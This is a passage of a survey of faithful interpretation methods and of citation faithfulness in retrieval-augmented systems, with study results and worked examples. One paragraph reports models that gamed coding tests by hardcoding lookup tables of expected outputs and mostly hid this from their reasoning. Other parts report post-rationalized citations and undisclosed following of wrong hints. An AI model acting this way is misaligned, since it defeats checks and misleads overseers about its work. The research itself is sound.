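To count black dogs, the "find" module should mark every dog, "filter" should keep the black ones, and "count" should count them. But if "find" marks only the black dogs and "filter" passes them all on, the answer is still right. Training on final answers alone does not reward one way of dividing the work over the other, as with reasoning shortcuts in concept models.

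In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested this on sentences that were true or false of a pair of photographs. They supplied the correct program for each sentence and compared each module's output with boxes that people had drawn around the right objects. The table gives the agreement as an F1 score, which could not exceed 0.89 because the modules could choose only from boxes that another program had proposed.

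| Version | Accuracy | Agreement with people's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible "count" module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Restricted "count" module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Restricted, modules trained on their own tasks | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| All three changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible "count" module received visual information about the objects, so it could recognise the relevant ones itself, regardless of what "find" and "filter" had marked. The restricted version received only the boxes and their probabilities, so the earlier modules had to mark the right objects.

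Hiding the other words closed a different side channel, in which "find" responds to "black" through the encoder state for "dogs". In one example, "find" missed every llama in a picture when it had access to the whole sentence, which included "eating", but found them once the researchers hid the other words.

The third change was to train "find" and "filter" directly, using another dataset that records where objects are. Together, the changes lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and raised agreement more than fourfold, to 0.47, though many module outputs were still wrong.

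Subramanian and colleagues also tested modules for answering questions about text. Adding a module that could answer directly from the passage raised the system's score from 60.8 to 63.5 but made the other modules' outputs less accurate. Training some of the modules on their own tasks made the outputs more accurate without lowering the score.

### Reasoning from selected facts

Many questions are hard to express as a program. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, kept the reasoning in ordinary language but restricted what the model could see at each step. Suppose a text states that Brian is a lion, Brian is white and Greg is a lion, and the question is what colour Greg is. The system repeats two operations:

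1. Selection: the model reads the question and the text, and picks a few facts. It can only choose facts that are already there. Here it picks the two about Brian.
2. Inference: the model sees only the selected facts, without the question, and draws a conclusion. Here it concludes that lions are white, and the system adds this to the available facts.

In the next round, the model selects the new rule and the fact that Greg is a lion, and concludes that Greg is white. The system stops after a fixed number of rounds and gives the last conclusion as its answer.

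On ten reasoning tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 58.75% of questions correctly with this method, 41.32% when it wrote out its reasoning in one go, and 2.94% when it answered directly. The last comparison is misleading because the model had to produce the exact wording of the answer. When it answered directly but could choose from a list, it answered 57.31% correctly. Much of the improvement may therefore come from producing answers in the right form.

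The inference step can't bypass the selected facts, but the selection step has access to the whole input, so its choice of facts can determine the answer, as a rationale selector's can. If the text also mentions a green lion, the record shows which lion the model used but not why it chose that one. Creswell and colleagues argue from the architecture that the reasoning is causal. They suggest that a user could replace a wrong conclusion and rerun the later steps, which would also be a good test of that claim.

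### Answering sub-questions separately

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a model split each question into smaller ones. For example, the question of whether The Shins formed before Paramore becomes two questions about when each band formed. In their strictest version, the model answers each sub-question in a separate context that doesn't include the original question. It then answers the original question in a context that includes all the sub-answers.

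They compared this with ordinary written reasoning and with a version that used sub-questions but kept everything in one context. One test inserted a mistake into the reasoning, let the model continue and counted how often the final answer changed. Another added a user remark suggesting a wrong answer. The experiments covered 1,200 questions and used a single model, related to Anthropic's Claude 1.3.

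| Measure | Ordinary reasoning | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Sub-questions alone produced most of the increase in sensitivity to mistakes. Separate contexts did more to reduce the effect of the wrong suggestion, because a context that contains only the question of when The Shins formed doesn't include the user's preferred answer. The remaining loss of 9.2 points is unsurprising, since the original question is in the model's context both when it writes the sub-questions and when it gives its final answer.

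The test with mistakes counts any change in the answer, so it gives weaker evidence that the answer depends on the explanation than the lookup puzzles with invented words do.

### Predicting the answer from the reasoning text alone

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, removed the question from the final step as well. Their model reads a question and writes a short piece of reasoning. The same model then has to predict the answer from this text alone. Training rewards text that makes the correct answer more likely:

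reward = ln P(answer | text) − ln P₀(answer | text₀)

P is the probability that the model in training assigns to the correct answer. P₀ and text₀ come from the original model, also without the question. If training raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. A penalty keeps the text close to what the original model would write.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with a version that could still see the question when it answered. The last column shows how much more accuracy the text-only model lost when they damaged the reasoning, for example by deleting words.

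| Task | Before training | Text only | Text and question | Extra loss from damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.3 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | 25.0 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 4.4 |
| Simple word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 11.2 |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | −1.5 |

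Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, mostly because of a large drop on MMLU. The text-only model was more sensitive to damage on four of the five tasks, as expected, since it had nothing else to read. On addition, the two models were about equally sensitive, so even the model that could see the question depended on its written steps.

A model's reasoning text can carry information beyond the ordinary meaning of its words, so Viteri and colleagues checked whether other models could use the text too. As training went on, the reasoning also made correct answers more likely for Mistral, Phi-3.5 and the much older GPT-2. This is good evidence that the useful information is in ordinary language, but weaker evidence that the reasoning steps matter, because a text that ends with the correct answer would help any reader even if the earlier steps were wrong.

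Viteri and colleagues claim only that the text is enough to produce the answer. The model could still compute an answer while reading the question and then write reasoning that fits it, as in the film review with "Iran".

### Blocking the question only during training

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) changes how the model learns but still lets the finished model see the question. One method stops the answer from drawing directly on the question when training updates the model. Another lets only the reasoning text contribute directly to the update. With either method, the finished model can still draw directly on the question when it answers, so testing is needed to show any improvement.

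In one experiment, models had to repair faulty code and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. They learned to write lookup tables of the expected outputs, a larger version of the hardcoded constant. Their code passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the models almost never mentioned the lookup tables in their reasoning. With three of the four new methods, the models mentioned the tables much more often but kept writing them.

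Jia and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints added. Updating the model only through its reasoning text did not reduce its accuracy on problems without hints. It followed wrong hints about as often as an ordinarily trained model, but when it did, the hint appeared in its reasoning about 90% of the time. As training went on, the ordinarily trained model became less likely to include the hints it followed in its reasoning.

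## Making a language model cite and quote its sources

Written reasoning can show how a model combined its facts, but not where it got them. Search assistants and research agents therefore cite documents so that readers can check claims without trusting the model. The cited passage is the intermediate step in these systems, but the model can usually answer without it.

Most systems that cite their sources use retrieval-augmented generation. A program splits a collection of documents into short passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar vectors, and adds them to the language model's input before the model answers. The model may still answer from its training data or invent details, as Willison (2025) points out in *Anthropic's new Citations API*. It can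 also take a fact from one passage and cite another.

A designer may want a citation to have up to five properties:

- The source exists.
- Any quotation from it is exact.
- The source supports the sentence.
- Every factual claim has a source.
- The model used the source to write the sentence.

Citation correctness means that the source supports the sentence. Citation faithfulness also requires that the source helped cause the model to write it.

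### What each method enforces

The table shows which properties each method guarantees by its construction.

| Method | Source exists | Quotation is exact | Source supports sentence | Every claim has a source | Source was used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations added after writing | Yes | If a program copies it | No | Yes, if a program cites for every sentence | No |
| Citations requested in the prompt | No | No | No | No | No |
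| Training with citation rewards | No | No | No, but more likely | No | No |
| Passages chosen before writing | Yes | If a program copies it | No | Only if every sentence needs a passage | Only in part |
| Pointers or constrained quotation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

A program that adds citations to a finished answer can find a real source for every sentence, but the source can't affect what the sentence says. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer factual questions from memory, then used a program to attach the best-matching Wikipedia passage to each sentence. These passages fully supported only 26.7% of the sentences, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT read five passages first and cited them as it wrote. The answers from memory contained almost as many of the expected facts (38.3% compared with 40.4%). Gao and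 colleagues found that these answers were often correct but worded unlike any passage the program could find.

Adding citations after an answer is written works better if the model had the documents while writing it. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a small add-on model that cites sources for another model's finished answers. For answers by Llama 3.1 70B, 65.9% of the add-on's citations were useful, compared with 58.1% of Llama's own. But the add-on's citations fully supported only 54.8% of the sentences, compared with 61.4% for Llama's.

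A developer can also just ask the model for citations. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment on AI search, uses a prompt modelled on commercial products to instruct the model to cite every factual sentence and use only the sources provided. A program can easily reject a source that isn't on the list, but it is much harder to detect when the model cites the wrong source from the list or makes a factual claim without a citation.

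Training can make good citations more likely. GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2022, learned from human preferences to give evidence for its answers. *SelfCite* (2025) uses the model's own probabilities instead of human ratings. Its rewards, which resemble the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores for rationales, are higher when the model's sentence becomes much less likely without the cited text and stays about as likely with that text alone. It improved citation correctness on a benchmark of long documents. The rewards favour sources that influence the model, but they don't guarantee that the trained model will cite the ones it used.

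Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reverse the usual order by having their system select short pieces of source text and then write from them. The selected pieces serve as the citations. They are far shorter than the pieces cited by earlier systems, which almost halved the time people needed to check facts.

In a strict version of this design, the writing model receives only the selected text. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* includes this version among its methods for answering questions about hospital notes. The design has the same weakness as a selector and predictor, because the choice of text may already determine the answer. The writing model can also add claims from memory and cite the selected text as their source.

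In the remaining method, software produces the quotation instead of the model. Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers using its Claude models, splits the supplied documents into sentences. The model outputs a pointer to one or more consecutive sentences, and the software copies their text. Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid. A program can give the same guarantee for quotations that the model writes itself by allowing it to write only words that continue a passage in its input.

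Anthropic's feature doesn't ensure that every claim has a citation. Anthropic's documentation instructs developers who extract data from a document to check that each value has one, and cautions that prompting only for structured data may produce few citations or none. The feature also has a small side channel, because developers can give each document a title and a description that the model can read but cannot cite. If a field guide were described as "edible species only", the description could change the answer about a mushroom without appearing in any citation.

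No method in the table guarantees that a source supports the sentence that cites it. Support depends on what the two texts mean, so a rule about their form cannot ensure it.

### How an exact quotation can mislead

Suppose someone asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat after boiling, and the system retrieves this passage from a field guide:

> People once believed that boiling makes this mushroom safe to eat. Several who tried it died.

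The system answers:

> Yes, but boil it first. According to the field guide, "boiling makes this mushroom safe to eat".

The answer is dangerously wrong even though the source exists, the quotation matches it exactly, the claim has a citation, and the model may well have used the passage. It is wrong because the quotation leaves out "People once believed that" and the sentence about the deaths.

Anthropic's feature can point to whole sentences, which would restore the missing words at the start but not the warning that follows. An interface that shows the surrounding paragraph would help more. A program that checks citations also needs this context, because it would accept this answer if given only the quoted words but could reject it if given the whole passage.

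In law, the missing context may be outside the document. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real source supports a legal claim only if it has authority for the relevant place, date and type of proceeding. A court decision might contain the exact sentence quoted but no longer support the claim, because a higher court has overturned it.

### Citation recall and precision

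*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced two measures of citation quality, citation recall and citation precision, and used human judges to score them. Gao and colleagues' benchmark, ALCE, has automatic versions of both, which rely on entailment. A text entails a sentence if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the sentence.

Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, entail. A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported.

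Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation counts only if the sentence has full support and the citation is not irrelevant. Let φ(text, s) be 1 if a text entails sentence s and 0 if it does not, and let C be all the passages cited for s. A passage c is irrelevant if

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

In other words, c does not support the sentence on its own, and the other passages support it without c.

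Take an answer about the death cap that draws on four passages:

- A: The death cap has white gills and a cup at its base.
- B: Death caps often grow under oaks.
- C: Half a death cap can kill an adult.
- D: The first symptoms appear 6 to 24 hours after the meal.

| Sentence in the answer | Passages cited | Full support | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The death cap has white gills and often grows under oaks. | A and B | Yes | 2 of 2 |
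| Half of one can kill an adult. | A and C | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The first symptoms appear within an hour. | D | No | 0 of 1 |

Two of the three sentences have full support, so recall is 2/3, or 67%. Three of the five citations are useful, so precision is 3/5, or 60%. In the sentence about half a death cap, passage A is irrelevant because passage C fully supports the sentence without it.

If the system dropped the citation for the false sentence about symptoms, recall would stay at 67% but precision would rise to 3/4, or 75%. A system can therefore raise its precision by leaving doubtful claims uncited, which is why an auditor needs both measures.

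Neither measure shows whether the answer is good. Gao and colleagues note that a system could get almost perfect recall and precision by copying the top search result and citing it. Their benchmark therefore also scores fluency and correctness.

### Automatic judges and their errors

Checking thousands of citations by hand is expensive, so most studies use a model to judge whether the cited text entails the sentence. ALCE uses TRUE, a model with 11 billion parameters trained on pairs of texts labelled by whether one entails the other. Gao and colleagues found that TRUE matched human judgments 85.1% of the time on whether a sentence was supported and 77.6% of the time on whether a citation was useful. One reason for the lower figure is that people gave credit for partial support, which TRUE cannot detect.

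Averages can be more accurate than single judgments, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. On one set of ChatGPT's answers, citation recall was 75.3% when measured with TRUE and 74.7% when judged by people. But the mistakes stop cancelling if a system selects answers that the judge scores highly. When Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest TRUE score, recall rose by 8.6 points when measured with TRUE but by only 4.6 points when judged by people. Training a model with such a judge's scores as the reward carries the same risk.

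Researchers can partly correct for a judge that leans in one direction. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, audited AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. Their judge, an open model called HallOumi, found support for 47.1% of the cited statements. They then checked 100 statements by hand. HallOumi had accepted 51 of the 67 that people considered supported (76.1%) and 3 of the 33 that people considered unsupported (9.1%). If s is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should therefore accept

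0.761s + 0.091(1 − s) = 0.471

which gives s = 0.567. Agnoli and colleagues report this corrected figure of 56.7%, with a margin of error from 45.3% to 68.6%. The margin is wide because the correction depends on only 100 manual checks, even though HallOumi judged 12,175 statements.

General-purpose language models may be better at judging whether a source supports a claim. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning to sort claims into five categories, from clearly supported to not mentioned. Two people also categorized 100 claims and settled their disagreements, and the model's category matched theirs for 98. However, they worked from the references that the model had matched to each claim, so they could have missed evidence that the model overlooked elsewhere.

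### How often deployed systems cite correctly

The usual baseline is the 2023 study by Liu, Zhang and Liang, in which people checked answers from four search engines. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

Xu and colleagues got a much better result when they audited AI Overviews. They entered 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews, from which they extracted 98,020 checkable claims. The cited pages supported 89.0% of these claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in any cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4% of the claims. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

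The true share of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%, because Xu and colleagues did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts were also wrongly flagged as unsupported, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

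Assistants did worse in a test on news. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union with the BBC, journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers. A third had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major accuracy problems. These figures count whole answers, so one bad citation may count against an answer with several good ones.

#### Research agents

Research agents run many searches and combine the results into a long report. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini that newer models have since replaced. A program checked whether each cited link worked, and a language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages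 were judged on topic, but only 39% to 77% of the citations were judged to support the facts.

Citations became less accurate when models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

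The scoring may understate these results. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even though the citation may belong to only some of them. Onweller and colleagues list 130 questions, but every success rate they report is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests that each model answered only 30.

Results from other evaluations of research agents vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 research tasks on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, drawn from real use of Perplexity, a search company, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Because results differ this much between tests, a percentage is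 hard to interpret without knowing the test's questions and scoring rules.

#### Legal tools

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a preregistered evaluation of commercial legal research tools, some of them advertised as free of hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries even though they retrieve real documents. In a separate study, general-purpose models without such tools hallucinated on at least 58% of queries.

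Newer models don't consistently invent fewer citations. In a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models, GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. By one public tracker's count, AI hallucinations have come up in 2,203 court matters, and more than half of these (1,264) date from 2026. The count shows that the problem is growing for courts, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

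Lawyers can find a made-up case by looking it up, but it takes longer to detect that a real case doesn't support the claim. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis questions such as whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answers sounded reasonable and cited real cases, but often misstated what was in them.

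#### Medical answers

SourceCheckup, an evaluation published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tested whether the sources that language models cite support the models' medical statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even for models that retrieve documents. Xu and colleagues report that 50% to 90% of answers lacked full support.

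In a more recent audit, Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and obtained 3,481 overviews. The support rate for cited statements was 56.7%, and 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Overviews with no citations at all were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

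This support rate is far below the 89.0% that Xu and colleagues found for the same product. Health was the best-supported topic in their audit, at 94.8%, so the subject alone cannot explain the gap. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked at the pages attached to each statement. Xu and colleagues also split sentences into single claims. If a sentence makes four claims and each independently has an 89% chance of being supported, the chance that all four are supported is 0.89⁴, or about 63%. Agnoli and colleagues' health questions were also longer and more complicated than most trending searches.

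Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Overviews with citations received 39.2% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 40.4% for overviews without citations. Among those with citations, the share of supported statements had almost no correlation with the score (0.01). One possible explanation is that Google's model answers largely from memory and finds matching pages afterwards. Agnoli and colleagues say they cannot settle this with their data and would need to compare the model's answers with and without retrieval.

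## Testing whether the cited source was used

To test whether a model used the pages it cites, researchers have to change what it reads and see how its answers and citations change, or examine its internal computation. Comparing an answer with the cited pages cannot show whether the model used them.

Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The cited document is one that the model retrieved.
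- The document supports the statement.
- The document helped cause the model to make the statement.

Audits of citation correctness check only whether the cited document supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues illustrate what this can miss with a hypothetical model that answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany. One of its documents states this, and another says only that Berlin has the best nightlife. Citing the first document is correct, but it is faithful only if the model took its answer from there. If the model post-rationalized, answering from memory and then finding the document, the citation is unfaithful. The model might also cite the nightlife document just because it contains the word "Berlin". A reader who checks the sources would notice that error but not the post-rationalized citation.

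Wallat and colleagues derive two testable predictions. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, a model that relied on it should change its statement or get the information from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues' planting test checks the prediction about irrelevant text:

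1. The model answers a question from retrieved documents and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short statement from the answer and append it to a document that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers the question again with the doctored document in its input.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the doctored document for the copied statement.

The copied statement may be as short as "Emperor penguin", which supports no claim on its own at the end of an unrelated text. Wallat and colleagues therefore treat a citation of the doctored document as a sign of post-rationalization.

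They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. When they planted the statement in a relevant document that the model had not cited, the model cited that document in 57% of cases. The figure was 55% for documents the model had already cited for something else, and 12% for random documents. These percentages cover only the answers that repeated the statement, which were 63% to 70% of the total.

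The low figure for random documents may partly reflect how Command R+ works. It first predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite, so it can discard a random document at that stage. It then writes the answer without citations, followed by a version with them.

### Running the test without the planted words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, point out that a model might have cited the doctored document anyway. They therefore run the same test without the planted words and subtract the result:

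attributable rate = P(cited | words planted) − P(cited | words not planted)

Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they copied the four consecutive words with the most letters. The table gives the results on Natural Questions, the set of real user questions that Wallat and colleagues also used.

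| Where the words were planted | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passage, not cited | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
| Passage from a different question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 |
| Passage cited for another sentence | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |

For passages that the model had already cited, the table includes citations anywhere in the answer. Khan and Bhuyan chose these passages because the model had cited them, so the citation rate started at 100% and could not rise. The rate of 84% after the planting is therefore not strong evidence of post-rationalization. The negative difference also doesn't show that planted words repel citations, because any edit that changes the answer can lower the rate.

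This undermines the 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported for such documents. They meant to count citations for the copied statement, but they describe the result as cases in which the model cited the doctored document. If they counted citations anywhere in the answer, the documents' earlier citations could account for the whole figure. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence that the words came from, planting did have an effect, of 10.6 to 19.7 points depending on the dataset. Of the four datasets, only the one with the 10.6-point effect had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

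Khan and Bhuyan's main measure uses relevant passages that the model had not cited. The rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. RAGTruth uses web text instead of Wikipedia articles and leads to longer answers, but Khan and Bhuyan can't tell whether either difference explains its low rate.

Khan and Bhuyan's control removes the planted words, which restores the original input, so the rate without them is zero by construction and any edit that disturbs the answer can only raise it. Some citations might have moved even if the researchers had added four unrelated words, and a control with such words would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of making any change. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, where the words may influence a model more than they would elsewhere.

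### Why the two studies' rates differ

On Natural Questions, the rate for relevant but uncited documents was 57% for Command R+ and 14.0% for Qwen. Khan and Bhuyan's control does not explain this gap, because the control rate was zero and subtracting it leaves the gap unchanged.

Part of the difference between the two studies' results comes from what the researchers counted. Wallat and colleagues left out answers that did not repeat the statement, whereas Khan and Bhuyan kept every case. Even if none of the omitted answers cited the doctored document, the rate for Command R+ across all cases would be 36% to 40%. Counting citations anywhere in the answer raises Qwen's rate only to 17.8%.

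The citation format probably matters more. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it can cite the doctored document alongside the original. Qwen had to cite exactly one passage per sentence, so the doctored passage had to replace the original. The models also differ in size and training, and Wallat and colleagues planted complete short statements instead of four-word fragments. Nobody has run both models under the same conditions, so it's unclear how much each difference contributes.

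### What a moved citation proves

In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked Qwen who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. Qwen correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode called "Christmas with the Joker". Qwen gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the passage about Ledger was still in the input.

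The case shows that four planted words can redirect a citation. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that the model cited a source it had not used, but the original answer may well have come from the article about Ledger. A model could take its answer from one passage and then choose what to cite by matching words. Without the planted words, this unreliable method would happen to lead it back to the article, and the citation would meet all three conditions for faithfulness.

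The planted words may also look like support. In a passage about the Joker, "Heath Ledger plays the" reads like a casting note with its last word missing. A careful reader would prefer the article, which names the film, but citing the plot summary is not absurd. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a citation like this could count as following the instruction to answer only from the passages, but they did not check by hand how often it does.

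The planted words might have influenced the second answer, since the model read them before writing it. Wallat and colleagues note that their test assumes adding irrelevant text does not change what the model bases its answer on. Confirming this assumption would require examining the model's internal states.

The test can also miss post-rationalization. A model that answers from memory and then searches carefully for the best supporting passage would cite the article about Ledger both times. The 14% rate therefore measures only how often added wording changes the model's choice of citation, and the true share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower.

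### Removing or altering the evidence

Replacing Ledger's name in the article with another actor's would test the Joker answer more directly. If the model still answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the altered article, the answer must have come from somewhere else. If it gave the new name, that would show that the article can control the answer, but not how much the model relied on the original article, which agreed with what the model had already learned.

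Deleting the cited passage is easier but less informative. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) reports such a test for a system that assesses possible money laundering and cites its evidence. The test scored how consistently the system updated its explanation and citations after a critical item was removed. The score was 0.57 with ordinary retrieval and 0.76 when the system also checked its explanations against altered cases. But a system has to drop a citation to a document that is no longer there, so a change in its decision would be stronger evidence that it had used the document.

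*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a careful way to alter evidence instead. The system under test decides whether patients qualify for clinical trials. When it rejects a patient, it cites reasons from the patient's chart. The test then has three steps:

1. A language model makes the smallest edits to the chart that remove the cited reasons.
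2. Another language model checks that the edits remove those reasons, leave other relevant facts alone, add no new obstacle and keep the chart medically coherent.
3. The original system assesses the edited chart.

If the cited reasons fully explain the rejection, the system should accept the patient after the chart is edited. The models that edit and check the chart do not receive the original verdict, so they cannot tailor the edits to reverse it.

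Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, changed the legal authority in a question and kept the facts the same. For example, they asked whether the facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture. The seven models they tested named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of answers. The models changed their verdicts in 30.0% to 76.7% of European human rights and US Supreme Court cases, and in 43.3% to 50.0% of contract cases.

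These figures are hard to interpret on their own, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also tested cases in which the correct verdicts differ. They also included the kind of control that the planting test lacks, by rewording the question without changing its meaning. On the questions about Articles 8 and 3, rewording altered 13.8% to 23.3% of five models' verdicts, while changing the article altered 31.0% to 58.6%. The models were therefore responding to more than the change in wording.

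In another of their tests, the models had to choose the correct legal holding for an excerpt from a US court decision. Replacing the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" changed at most 21.7% of the choices. This is weak evidence that the models ignored the precedent, because the text around the name stayed the same and could still indicate the right holding.

### Estimating the effect of every source

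Deleting one passage at a time can give the wrong result when several passages contain the same fact. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead deletes many combinations of sentences to find the sources that caused a statement. The paper calls this contributive attribution and distinguishes it from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support the statement. If a model makes a false claim because it misread a sentence, corroborative attribution may find nothing, but contributive attribution should find the misread sentence.

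ContextCite works on a response that the model has already written:

1. It makes 32 versions of the input, each time keeping or deleting every sentence at random.
2. For each version, it calculates how likely the model would be to write the same response.
3. It converts each probability p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, and fits a formula that predicts this number by adding up a weight for each sentence present.
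4. It uses the weights as scores for how much each sentence contributed.

The fitting method sets most of the weights to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so 32 versions can be enough. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the input's 98 sentences accounted for most of the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in the input, and ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

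Suppose two pages state that a mushroom is deadly, and either is enough for the answer. A test that deletes one page at a time would give both a score of zero, because the other page still supports the answer. In ContextCite's random versions, the other page is missing half of the time, so each page gets about half of the full effect. With ten such pages, deleting one matters only if the other nine are also missing, which happens in about one of every 512 versions. ContextCite would then probably find no source at all, although the answer depends on the pages as a group.

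A low score can also mean that the model learned the fact in training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that users may be confused when a source supports a statement but gets a low score. But someone looking for post-rationalization wants to detect exactly these cases. Deleting all the sources at once helps distinguish the two explanations. If the answer remains just as likely, the model probably didn't need the sources.

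The method has two other problems. If a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and is therefore 34 years old, the age may appear to have no source, because the model can calculate it from the birth year it has already written. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, for example by changing who "he" refers to.

The calculation takes about 32 times as much compute as writing the response, although the same 32 versions work for every statement in it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reduces the compute needed by learning in advance how to predict the effects of deletions from attention weights.

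### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who have access to a model's internal calculations can measure the influence of its sources more finely. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start by comparing the model's predictions for each word with and without the retrieved documents:

mᵢ = D(Pᵢ with documents ‖ Pᵢ without documents)

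Pᵢ is the probability distribution for the i-th word of the answer, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is tiny if the documents raise the probability of "Berlin" from 0.98 to 0.99, so that word needs no citation, but it is large if they raise the probability of an unfamiliar name from 0.05 to 0.90. For each word with a large divergence, the method calculates how sensitive the model's preference for that word is to each word in the documents, then cites the documents that contain the most influential words.

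One version of the method compares the documents' effect on each word with the average effect across the sentence, so it may cite a document even when the documents barely affected any of the words. Another version uses a fixed threshold, set using examples that people labelled.

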